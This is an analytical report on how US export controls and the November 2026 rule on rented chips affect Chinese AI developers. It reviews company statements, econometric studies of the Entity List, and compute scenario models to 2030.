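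| Alibaba | Next Qwen, November 2026 | Its own T-Head chips, number unknown | Under way |

Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, has been on the Entity List since January 2025, which gives it a stronger reason than most developers to stop using Nvidia chips. Six days after its shares began trading in Hong Kong, it presented GLM-Image, an image generator, as a leading model trained entirely on Chinese chips. The claim may well be true, but GLM-Image is far smaller than Z.ai's language models. Z.ai advertised that GLM-5, its February 2026 flagship, could run on chips from Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese suppliers once trained. Some news sites misreported this as meaning that Z.ai had trained GLM-5 on those chips.

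Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on an earnings call in November 2026 that the company was training its next Qwen model on chips from its chip subsidiary, T-Head, according to TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026). Alibaba had reportedly used T-Head chips for smaller models since early 2025. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Wu told analysts the current chips could support training even for "ultra-large-scale" models. Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so it benefits from making these claims.

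T-Head has sold enough chips to make the plan possible. By ChinaTalk's count, the chips it sold by the end of 2025 had the computing power of 70,500 H100s. A fifth of that, at the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 100 days. But because T-Head's chips are less powerful, Alibaba would have to link 94,000 of them to match 14,000 H100s, with many more connections and parts that can fail. Wu did not say how large the run is or whether Alibaba is using T-Head chips for all of it.

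### Full servers and empty data centres

Developers have often run short of chips to serve their users. In February 2025 DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments for its programming interface for almost three weeks because its servers were full. Z.ai capped new subscriptions to its coding service in January 2026 and raised prices by at least 30 percent the next month. When DeepSeek launched V4, it told customers that a shortage of high-end computing power limited how much of the Pro version it could offer. It said it expected to lower the price once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems arrived in volume. DeepSeek had little to gain from disclosing the shortage, since it advertises low prices.

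Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that serving customers took most of his team's computing power, whereas OpenAI could devote large amounts to research. *A big lesson of my China visit*, published in Understanding AI by a writer who toured several Chinese developers, also concludes that compute shortages are holding them back. The companies chose what to show their visitors, but their complaints about shortages match the limits they placed on paying customers.

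A shortage of computing power for serving users is weak evidence about the effect of export controls, because American developers have also rationed access when demand grew faster than their data centres. Keeping a model's weights private is even weaker evidence. Alibaba does this with its largest Qwen models, which sends customers to its own servers, but a company very short of chips might prefer to publish the weights and let others run the model.

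In March 2025 *MIT Technology Review* cited Chinese press reports that up to 80 percent of China's newly built computing capacity was unused. The monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had fallen from a peak of 180,000 yuan to 75,000, or about $1.80 per chip-hour. Local governments and companies with no experience of AI had rushed to build data centres, sometimes to get subsidies or cheap electricity, and had built them where power was cheap instead of close to users.

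Such sites are of little use to a developer that needs one large cluster. Suppose a province has 40 data centres with 500 chips each, and half the chips in each are idle. The province has 10,000 idle chips, but a developer that needs 10,000 linked chips cannot start its run because they are spread across 40 sites. The idle chips may also be too old, have too little memory for a large model, or come from several makers with incompatible software. Most reports of empty buildings date from early 2025, before AI agents greatly increased the demand for inference.

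In November 2026, Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, expected a shortage of computing power to delay its next model, yet its income from renting out AI processors had grown by more than 30 percent in a quarter, according to 卫夕指北 (2026), in *小微日活3000万*, a Chinese commentary on its results. Better software had greatly increased the number of tokens Tencent got from each chip. Tencent can rent out the chips this frees from inference, but they cannot necessarily replace a large cluster of new Nvidia processors abroad.

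### The delays of November 2026

| Company | What it or its insiders expect | What had already happened by late November |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Longer training for the next Hunyuan model | It was leaving some prepaid computing contracts |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 at the end of 2026, or in early 2027 or later | The model missed its November date |
| Moonshot | Twelve months or more between major models instead of six, if it loses all computing power abroad | No delay yet |
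| Alibaba | Cloud growth of 30–45 percent instead of 53 percent | No slowdown yet |

On 18 November, two days after the government published the rule on rented chips, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the next version of Hunyuan would take longer to train. "It sets everyone back in China", he said of the rule. Lau had sounded more confident in May 2025, when he assured investors that Tencent had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models.

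Tencent had released a major version of Hunyuan about every two months since spring, most recently on 4 November, so observers expected the next around the turn of the year. Lau gave no new date. 卫夕指北 notes that revenue had missed forecasts and operating profit had fallen by 6 percent, so he had some reason to blame an outside cause. But he had already published those results, and a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Tencent also gave up contracts it had paid for in advance, which is harder to explain if the outside cause was only an excuse.

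Tencent did not expect the rule to hurt inference. James Mitchell, its chief strategy officer, said the company could run its models on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Mitchell had a motive to reassure cloud customers, but his claim is consistent with the experience of DeepSeek, which kept Ascend chips for inference when they failed at training. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* reports that Tencent's capital spending will stay near this year's level.

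Alibaba's warning is the easiest to quantify. Its AI and cloud revenue was 61 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026. Another year of 53 percent growth would raise quarterly revenue to 93 billion, while growth of 30 to 45 percent would raise it to only 79 to 88 billion, which is 5 to 15 percent less. Wu expected growth to recover to 50 percent or more by 2028, when T-Head should be producing far more chips. *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026), a post in a markets newsletter, adds that Alibaba may scale back its plan for 20 gigawatts of data centres until those chips arrive. Wu said it was "too early" to know the effect on Qwen. *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (Global Times, 2026) reports him saying that the pace of new models would become "more controllable" with the extra capacity of 2027 and 2028, which suggests that he expects less control until then.

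The news about Z.ai and Moonshot comes from unnamed insiders cited in a Reuters report, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), carried by The Business Times. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One insider attributed the delay partly to American companies' improved safeguards against distillation. This is more credible than a complaint about chips because it is awkward for a Chinese developer's associates to admit. EconoTimes presents the new rule as the cause of this first delay, but the rule cannot have contributed much because it took effect only on 19 November. The insider said the rule could cause a second delay, to the first quarter of 2027 or later. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models about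 three times its size.

Moonshot's case depends most on rented chips. KIberblick's German news report *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites The Information's finding that Nvidia processors abroad were crucial to Kimi K3. A 12-month interval after Kimi K3's July 2026 release would put Kimi K4 in mid-2027. If each flagship needs a fixed amount of compute, a doubled interval between releases implies that Moonshot gets about half its computing power from abroad, somewhat more than ChinaTalk's estimate of about a third for China as a whole.

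Six months between releases might add less than six months to China's lag. Under the formula used earlier, halving a developer's compute delays it by about three months, because it can adopt better methods as they appear instead of finishing the run it originally planned. Moonshot's forecast also assumes that the company loses all its foreign computing power, but the rule still allows smaller data centres to serve Chinese customers.

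These statements are the most direct evidence so far that the controls slow Chinese AI. Executives of two large companies named a particular rule and told investors what it would cost them, even though the admission gives the US government a reason to keep the rule. Benchmark comparisons are less direct, because the scores also depend on talent, money and distillation. Prices are weaker evidence of the same effect. The Business Times reports that the rent for an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, and that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. But AI shares were falling at the same time, which could also have lowered rents. Inside China, prices for restricted chips have risen, according to EconoTimes.

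The size of the slowdown is unclear, because almost everything the companies described in November was a forecast, made before they knew how many licences Washington would grant or how well their own chips would work. The crackdown on distillation came at the same time and had already contributed to a delay at Z.ai. Release dates are also an imperfect measure, since a company can meet one with a smaller model or miss it and release a better one. According to Sun, companies are watching how soon Chinese developers release models trained on domestic chips, and how those compare with models trained on Nvidia's. Alibaba's next Qwen could be the first large test, if the company discloses which chips it used for training.

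## Studies that compare restricted firms with others

Tencent and Alibaba have told investors what the November 2026 rule will cost them, but neither can observe how it would have done without the rule. Economists can better estimate a restriction's effect by comparing restricted companies with similar unrestricted ones. Most of their studies concern the Entity List and test whether American suppliers stop selling, whether Chinese buyers find replacements, and whether they then shrink or do less research. No study has yet isolated the effect of restrictions on frontier models.

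### How the comparisons work

Suppose the US government puts a group of Chinese companies on the Entity List, and their average revenue rises by 10 percent over the next three years. A trend line would suggest that the listing did no harm. But if similar companies that stayed off the list grew by 30 percent, the listing probably cost the first group a good deal of growth. A difference-in-differences study makes this subtraction:

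effect = change in restricted firms − change in comparison firms

In the example, the effect is 10 − 30, or minus 20 percentage points. A pandemic or a boom that affects both groups equally cancels out, and so do lasting differences between them, such as size. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the restriction. Researchers check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable, though still not proven.

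A stock market event study measures how a company's share price reacts to an announcement over days instead of years. The researcher estimates how the shares normally move with the market. Suppose they usually fall 1.2 percent when the market falls 1 percent. If the market falls 1 percent on the day of an announcement and the shares fall 3.7 percent, the extra 2.5 percentage points are the "abnormal return". Little else usually changes within a few days, so the announcement is the likely cause. But the result reflects only what investors expect, and it can miss part of the effect if some of them saw the restriction coming and sold earlier.

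### Losses to American suppliers

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used both methods. They identified American companies whose Chinese customers the US government had added to the Entity List or two related lists. The event study covered 250 such additions between 2010 and 2022, affecting 156 suppliers. On average, the suppliers' shares fell 2.5 percent relative to their expected value within 20 days, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion in total. The total is rough, because it seems to apply the average percentage to the average company's value, and the largest suppliers may have lost a smaller percentage.

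The study then compared affected suppliers with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China, but not to restricted customers. Over the next three years, the affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent relative to the others and their employment by 6.6 percent, while their capital spending did not change detectably. They also ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, perhaps because they feared these customers would resell the goods or be listed next. They did not replace the lost customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries.

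The weakest point in this second part is how the study dates the restriction. Chinese companies often enter the lists several times, as officials find more subsidiaries, and Crosignani and colleagues used only first listings that the supplier's shares had clearly reacted to. A supplier whose shares fell sharply may have had other bad news that month. However, the rule excluded only 17 of 156 cases, and they report similar but less precise results without it. The share price data also end in 2022, so they mostly miss the country-wide limits on AI chips. Nvidia has since found plenty of buyers outside China, whereas the suppliers in this study generally could not.

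These results confirm that the controls stop sales and cost American companies money. Critics argue that lost revenue will also weaken American research, but the evidence is mixed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a CSIS study by Andreas Schumacher that found no harm to innovation at thirty companies, but *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) cites another study in which innovation fell at American suppliers of restricted products.

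CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a debate with one of the New York Fed paper's authors, includes the reply that a company's position relative to foreign competitors matters more than its lost profits. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) provides some evidence on relative losses. It measures how much the two countries' technologies depended on each other and what happened to companies when that dependence weakened. SCCEI's *How Does “Decoupling” Affect Firm Performance and Innovation*, a Stanford University brief on an earlier draft, reports that American companies lost half as much value as Chinese ones. However, decoupling has many causes besides export controls, including Chinese policy.

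### Whether Chinese buyers found replacements

Chinese companies on the lists replaced their lost American suppliers fairly quickly. Crosignani and colleagues found that the companies' total number of suppliers hardly changed, because they added Chinese suppliers. Revenue also rose at non-American companies that already supplied the listed companies. A count of suppliers doesn't show whether the new suppliers' products are as good.

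Bonnet and colleagues, economists at the European Commission, examined the controls that apply to all of China. They used monthly exports of 32 chip-related product categories from seven economies between January 2017 and August 2024. They simultaneously compared restricted products with unrestricted ones, China with other destinations, and the months before a rule with the months after.

| Exports to China | Estimated effect of the US controls |
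|---|---|
| Chips from the United States | Down 21–36% |
| Chipmaking equipment from the United States | No clear effect |
| Chipmaking equipment from the other economies together | Up 66% |
| of which from the European Union | Up 139% |
| of which from Japan | Up 65% |
| Chips from Taiwan | Down 26% |

The rise in equipment exports was worth about $11.5 billion a year. This supports the view that American limits on tools did little while allies kept selling, but the size of the rise is uncertain. China was subsidising new fabs at the same time, which could have raised demand for the machines that the United States had restricted. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in Chinese demand for broad groups of products, the increase shrank to 37 percent. Some of it was also stockpiling ahead of the Dutch and Japanese rules, which brings purchases forward without adding to them in the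 long run.

The chip figures are weak evidence about AI. Customs categories group AI chips such as Nvidia's H100 with ordinary processors, and most of Nvidia's AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so American export records omit many of them.

*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) tested whether the controls also reduced the flow of knowledge. It found that American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent in restricted fields, compared with unrestricted ones. But an American company that can't sell a product in China has less reason to patent it there, and Chinese engineers can still read the patents it files in the United States.

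### Smaller companies, but not clearly less research

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares 149 Chinese companies on the Entity List with about 2,100 similar ones that were not on it. Its authors work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They estimate that listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, total assets by 36 percent and employment by 33 percent. Listing had no significant effect on solvency, so most of the companies survived.

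These effects are surprisingly large, and may partly reflect business that moved elsewhere. Albertson and colleagues could not observe whether listed companies set up new affiliates to get around the restriction. If a company moved half its sales to an affiliate, its own reported sales would fall by half while the group's total stayed the same. Some orders may also have gone to companies in the comparison group, which would make the gap look wider. The sample covers only about an eighth of the Chinese entries on the list, and its companies had about 640 employees on average, far fewer than Huawei or Alibaba.

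Findings on research and patents differ even in direction. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper, found that listed companies filed fewer patents. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found no increase in research spending. But *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) and *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) both found that listed companies did more research. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a large increase in innovation after an American rule from 2007.

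| Study | Restricted companies | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Drawn from 182 on the Entity List | Companies in the same sector with similar patent records | Patents down 9.9%, or 14% adjusted for quality |
| Hayakawa and Yang | On the Entity List, 2015–2022 | Matched companies | No rise in research spending, or in its share of revenue |
| Hu and colleagues | Publicly traded manufacturers under export controls | Other publicly traded manufacturers | Research intensity up 16.6% the next year |
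| Zhang and colleagues | On the Entity List, traded on mainland exchanges, 2017–2022 | Other companies on those exchanges | More patent applications and research spending |
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of goods controlled in 2007 | Importers of goods dropped from the draft rule | Research spending up 49%, patents up 41% |

Part of the disagreement may come from how research intensity is measured. It is usually research spending divided by revenue, so it can rise when revenue falls, even if the company does no more research. If a company keeps spending 10 million yuan on research while its revenue falls from 100 million to 86 million, its research intensity rises by 16 percent, about as much as Hu and colleagues found.

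Selection bias is the main threat to Zhang and colleagues' findings. American officials list companies partly because they are advancing in sensitive fields, and such companies would probably have increased their research anyway. The Chinese government also has good reason to subsidise a company that the United States has just sanctioned, and a comparison with unlisted companies can't separate the effect of the subsidy from that of the sanction. Hayakawa and Yang also face the selection problem, because matching accounts only for differences that researchers can observe. If their listed companies were already advancing faster than the matched ones, the listing could have set them back even though the study found no increase.

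Patents are also a poor measure because one can cover a minor change or a major invention, and a sanctioned company has more reason to keep its best methods secret. Cao and colleagues adjusted for quality by counting how often later patents cited each one, and found that the whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Companies without such partners filed no fewer patents and may have filed more. The companies with the most valuable patents also lost less than others, so the average decline is a doubtful guide to China's strongest developers. It also comes from companies listed between 2013 and 2019, before the limits on AI chips.

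### The 2007 rule

Liu and colleagues use the most convincing comparison group. In 2006 the United States proposed to control 77 categories of goods that the Chinese military might use, then dropped 18 after public comments and a review. The study compares companies that had imported the remaining goods with companies that had imported only the dropped ones. Officials were choosing among products, so they did not single out a company for being strong.

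The restricted importers bought 89.5 percent less of the controlled goods from the United States and 55 percent less worldwide, so other countries did not replace the lost supply. They did more research, but their sales fell by 3.4 percent and their capital by 5.7 percent relative to the comparison group. Han and colleagues also find that decoupling leads Chinese companies to patent more but profit less, because they spend money reinventing what they used to buy.

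Officials kept the goods with the clearest military uses on the control list, and China may have been promoting those same technologies. This is the main weakness of the comparison, because such promotion could also have increased patents and research spending. When Liu and colleagues matched the importers more closely, the increase in patents remained but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant.

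They also report that Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods filed 361 percent more patents related to them. The percentage is so high because the starting point was tiny. Patents rose by about 0.07 per company a year, from roughly 0.02. The records of who supplied whom date from 2014, seven years after the rule. A company that had invented a good substitute was more likely to be a supplier by then, so the study may have selected companies that had already succeeded.

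Even so, two other studies have similar findings. Han and colleagues find that productivity and originality rose at companies upstream of the sanctioned ones, and Cao and colleagues find a modest rise in patents in upstream fields. Both also find losses downstream. The upstream gains are consistent with the recent growth of Chinese toolmakers. AI developers are downstream because they use chips, so gains at chip companies could take years to reach them.

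### Research output and open models

Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2024) come closer to measuring scientific output in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-Authors?* They studied the China Initiative, an American programme launched in 2018 that made joint research with China harder. After it began, the average quality of publications fell among Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans. The study covers the loss of colleagues, not chips, so it provides no direct evidence about computing power.

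*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) counts how often programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, copied language model projects around four American policy dates, and compares this with how often they copied other projects. The timing makes any effect hard to attribute to the policies. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the chip controls of October 2022, and DeepSeek released V3 in the same month as the rules of December 2024. Both releases drew programmers to language models for reasons unrelated to export controls. The study also infers a programmer's region from the time of day, which can't distinguish Beijing from Singapore. Finally, the number of copies measures interest in a model rather than its capability.

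### Why frontier models are so hard to test

Albertson and colleagues explain that their method needs similar companies that are still unrestricted, so it fails once a whole industry is restricted. This problem applies to Chinese AI developers. They all lost legal access to the A100 and H100 in the same month of 2022, which left no similar unrestricted companies to compare them with.

Z.ai may be an exception, because it is also on the Entity List. A researcher could compare it with the five other developers that American agencies accused of distillation. But if the listing had no effect and each developer was equally likely to improve most slowly after it, Z.ai would still have a one-in-six chance of coming last. Researchers usually want that chance to be below one in twenty. The other five were also under the chip limits, so the comparison could measure only the extra effect of the listing.

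Other countries also make a poor comparison group. Only the United States has an AI industry similar in size to China's, and the controls affect it too. The controls can leave more chips for American buyers, and because Chinese developers learn from American models, faster progress in the United States may also speed up progress in China.

The rule on rented chips offers a better opportunity for comparison because developers depend on them to different degrees. Moonshot relies heavily on chips abroad, while Alibaba has its own. If Moonshot's releases slowed down more than Alibaba's, the rule would be a plausible cause. But the comparison would miss any delay the two shared. If the rule set Moonshot back six months and Alibaba four, the comparison would show an effect of two months. That would be a lower bound on Moonshot's delay, provided that Alibaba did not benefit from it.

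## Scenario models of tighter and looser controls

Comparison studies can measure a rule's effects only after it has had time to work. To estimate what the November 2026 limits on rented chips will do by 2030, analysts build scenario models, which add up the computing power each country would get from each source under different policies. The results depend almost entirely on the assumptions.

### A small model

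Most of these models keep accounts for each country, one year at a time:

compute at year's end = compute at the start − retired chips + domestic output + legal imports + smuggled chips + change in rented chips

Domestic output is the number of AI chips for which a country can both make processors and find memory. The example below uses figures from earlier sections, in millions of H100e.

| 2026 | United States | China |
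|---|---|---|
| Compute at the start | 14.4 | 2.8 (1.0 of it rented) |
| Retired, 5% of owned chips | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| New chips from the country's own designers | 18.0 | 1.1 |
| Legal imports of H200s | – | 0 |
| Smuggled chips | – | 0.6 |
| Growth in rented chips | – | 1.0 |
| Compute at the end | 31.7 | 5.4 |

The American additions are 78 percent of Nvidia's expected output. They leave out Google's and Amazon's chips, so they are too low. The Chinese output is Huawei's, scaled up to include other designers. The retirement rate and the growth in rentals are guesses. With these inputs the United States ends the year with 5.9 times China's compute. Changing one or two inputs shows which of them matter:

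| Changed assumption | American compute as a multiple of China's |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| 15% of owned chips retire instead of 5% | 5.8 |
| No new smuggling | 6.6 |
| No rented chips | 9.3 |
| No new smuggling and no rented chips | 11.3 |
| Chinese output doubles | 4.9 |
| Three million H200s arrive | 3.8 |

Rented chips have such a large effect because a government can end all the rentals at once, whereas a crackdown on smuggling doesn't remove the chips already in China. Over several years, growth rates matter more than any of these one-off changes. If China's compute grows 30 percent faster than America's each year, the ratio of American to Chinese compute falls by more than half in three years.

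### Rhodium Group's paths to 2030

On 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group published two scenarios that compare the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies. In the transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese developers keep renting American chips abroad, but only through the large American cloud companies. In the enforcement scenario, the administration and Congress restrict remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Each scenario has a version in which Chinese chip production grows slowly and one in which it grows fast.

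| Policy | Chinese production | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 | China's annual growth compared with America's | Implied lag in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Weak | 7 | 5 | 12% faster | 7 months |
| Transactional | Strong | 7 | 3 | 33% faster | 5 months |
| Enforcement | Weak | 12 | 17 | 11% slower | 13 months |
| Enforcement | Strong | 12 | 5 | 34% faster | 7 months |

The ratios come from Rhodium Group, and the growth rates are calculated from them. The lags come from the formula used earlier, with compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving threefold a year.

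Enforcement raises the ratio of US to Chinese compute from 6 to 12 in 2027, halving the compute China would otherwise have had. Chinese factories can't change much that quickly, so the increase comes from cutting off foreign supply. By 2030, Chinese production matters as much as policy. If the United States has 100 units of compute that year in every scenario, China has 20 or 33 units under the transactional policy and 6 or 20 under enforcement, depending on how strong its production is. Strong production adds about 14 units under either policy, and looser access also adds about 14, whether production is strong or weak. Strong production changes the ratio far more under enforcement, from 17 to 5, only because China starts with so little compute.

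China gets 20 units in two of the four versions. In one, most are American chips that Washington could switch off, and in the other, most are Chinese. China could therefore be dependent or largely self-sufficient at a ratio of 5, and much of the policy dispute is about which the United States should prefer.

Epoch AI's forecast of Huawei's output gives some reason to doubt the strong version. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM in 2028 as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and to get nine times as much computation out of each gigabyte. Multiplying these puts Huawei's output at about 1 percent of Nvidia's compute. If smugglers brought in ten times as much HBM as China made, Huawei would still reach only about 11 percent. Other Chinese designers would add to that, and China would have two more years to catch up by 2030. But to have a fifth of America's compute by then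 without foreign chips, China would need its memory makers or chip designers to do much better than Epoch AI expects.

Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy somewhere between its two scenarios, because fear of Chinese retaliation and White House infighting over technology policy will keep the United States from committing to either. It also argues that both policies require closing loopholes first. Chinese developers have little reason to accept supervised access through an American cloud company if they can rent the same chips elsewhere without supervision.

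### Three million H200s and a nine-month lag

When the Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would allow H200 sales to China, McGuire projected the effects of Nvidia selling three million of the chips there in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. The sales would have taken about 9 percent of the computing power Nvidia produced in the first year and 3 percent in the second. The first year's chips alone would have exceeded what China's own factories could make in any year until 2028 or 2029. Split equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, they would have given each company 750,000, enough to build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest then operating.

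McGuire used high estimates of Huawei's output to avoid exaggerating the effect of the sales. But the conclusion depends on the figure of three million chips, which was an assumption about demand and permission. At 300,000 chips, the same reasoning would have implied a modest boost.

The forecasts of November 2026 predict the opposite. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, and blames export controls, domestic chips that are still maturing and the crackdown on distillation. Tao (2026), in the state-run Global Times article *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, says CNBC also reported that the gap could widen through 2027.

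A lag of nine months is a plausible upper limit. Kimi K3 was four to five months behind in July 2026, and halving a developer's compute adds about three months under the formula. The loss of distillation could account for the rest. But Chinese models already took eight or nine months to match American ones on Epoch AI's index in early 2026, before any of the new restrictions, so a nine-month lag in 2027 would not by itself show that the restrictions caused it.

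### How earlier forecasts turned out

CNAS (2025) predicted in July that the gap in AI capabilities between the United States and China should widen if technical trends continued and the chip controls increasingly held China back. By mid-2026, China's lag had probably shrunk by two or three months. BNN Bloomberg's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report from September, also describes China as closing the gap. CNAS could answer that the controls held China back less than it had assumed, because so many chips reached Chinese developers through smuggling and rentals. That defence is reasonable, but a forecast with such a condition is hard to prove wrong. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a three- to six-month lag has been more accurate so far.

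A forecast from early 2026 broke down China's new computing power for the year by source. It expected legally imported H200s to provide about 60 percent, Huawei's chips 25 percent, and smuggling and illegal production abroad the rest. Its total was 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips or their equivalent. At about 2.3 H100e each, the forecast compares with later estimates as follows:

| Source of new compute in 2026 | Forecast in H100e | Later estimate in H100e |
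|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 440,000 | None sold by April, no public count since |
| Huawei | 180,000 | 880,000 |
| Smuggling and production through proxies | 110,000 | About 620,000 |
| Total | 730,000 | About 1.5 million |

The later figures are also estimates, and the categories don't match exactly, but the forecast was evidently far too high for the H200 and far too low for everything else. The later total is about twice the forecast total and slightly above the top of the forecast's 90 percent range.

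Many people made the same mistake about the H200. Most of the debate in Washington was about what the United States should permit, but the Chinese government then held up the purchases. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* describes the shipments as stuck in "regulatory limbo", and in late November Tao still referred to a halt. A model that includes American licences but not Chinese ones can be badly wrong even if all its technical inputs are right.

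### Four policies

Supporters of denial want to keep as much compute as possible from China. McGuire argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, so advanced hardware is the one important input it lacks. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues that frontier AI increasingly rewards scale. Supporters see Huawei's weakness as evidence that the controls work, and think it would be an odd reason to relax them. CSIS describes denial as half of a strategy, with the other half being to build data centres faster in the United States and partner countries.

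*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, estimates that the United States has nine times China's compute, and that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because research is hard to divide among more machines and workers, 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root. If enforcement doubled the developer's compute advantage to 7 times, its research would be about 2.7 times as fast as the Chinese developer's, an increase of some 40 percent in its relative speed.

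Running AI systems is easier to scale up, since nine times the compute can run roughly nine times as many AI workers of the same quality. Parrack supposes that China, with one unit of compute to America's nine, puts half of it into research. An American developer could match that and leave the United States with 8.5 units for other uses, 17 times China's remaining 0.5. Parrack concludes that the United States can slow its frontier research for safety's sake, as long as it keeps its lead in chips and protects its models from theft. This gives people who worry about AI safety a reason to support strict controls, even if they have no interest in American dominance.

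Jensen Huang of Nvidia wants to sell China older chips. As Rhodium Group summarises the argument, tighter controls would speed up China's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument, but it makes good commercial sense regardless, because a company that writes its software for Nvidia's chips will find it expensive to leave, and every order Nvidia loses can pay for Huawei's next design. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025.

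An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, makes a related case against denial. It notes that Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 percent of the traffic among the top models in 2026. The article suggests that the controls pushed China to build a cheap, open alternative and give it away. OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around on price, so its figures are weak evidence of which model is best, but they are a fair sign that cheap Chinese models have found users.

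Huang's policy is hard to carry out because it needs a chip that China will buy and that the United States can safely sell. Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20, which was poor for training, and then held up the much better H200. They might buy a still better chip, but it would also do more to close the gap.

Providing access through American clouds, as in Rhodium Group's transactional scenario, avoids part of this problem. The chips stay under American control, nobody can resell them or take them apart, and the provider can cut off a customer. Chatham House favours a broader version with several layers, which it considers much harder to get around than one. These layers include checks on who uses powerful systems through the cloud and limits on what they can ask a model to do.

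Using cloud access as leverage, however, requires providers to know their customers and tell the government about them, and none of the four largest American providers would tell ChinaTalk how much capacity they supplied to Chinese companies. The power to cut customers off also makes the service less attractive. After November 2026, a Chinese developer would be unwise to plan a year-long project around chips if Washington can withdraw access to them within three months.

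The fourth policy is to trade the controls for other benefits. The United States suspended its rule on affiliates of listed companies as part of the 2025 truce, and it asked for a quarter of the proceeds from H200 sales. Since China has its own ways of hurting American industry, a concession on chips may secure something valuable in return. But people who believe that compute decides the AI contest will think almost nothing offered in return is enough. Chatham House doesn't believe that, but it still objects to bargaining with chips, because policy reversals leave allies unable to plan.

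The Trump administration has combined all four. Tao reports that on 29 November its economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, said it would tighten the controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. Hassett also said that sales of the next generation would face stricter procedures, which suggests that the administration has not ruled out future sales.

### Beijing's position

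China's Commerce Ministry said on 17 November that it firmly opposed the remote access rule. It argued that the rule interferes with normal business between Chinese and foreign companies and makes global supply chains less stable. The government's statements on the H200 have been less clear than its conduct, which suggests that it is willing to give up useful American chips for a while to create a market for Chinese ones.

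The Chinese telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang told the Global Times that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time", because large training clusters are so expensive. He said the most advanced lithography machines were still a bottleneck. But he thinks China can match or beat the United States at making practical AI cheap enough for wide use. More than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to an official estimate.

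Ma Jihua, another analyst in Tao's article, said that companies that had intended to run models on H200s would have to change their plans, and that a long halt could speed up the move to domestic chips. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), an AFP report, cites experts who expect similar effects from the American restrictions, with less access to chips in the short term and a stronger incentive to develop Chinese ones.

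### Lost sales and strained partners

Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China. Tom's Hardware has since put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero, though that figure probably excludes the weaker chips that IDC counts.

The lost revenue is easy to overstate, because Nvidia loses nothing when another buyer takes a chip at the same price, and McGuire notes that Nvidia could barely keep up with American demand. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, three million H200s would have brought in $75 billion, of which the US government would have taken almost $19 billion. The loss would become much more serious if the AI boom ended and Nvidia had chips left over.

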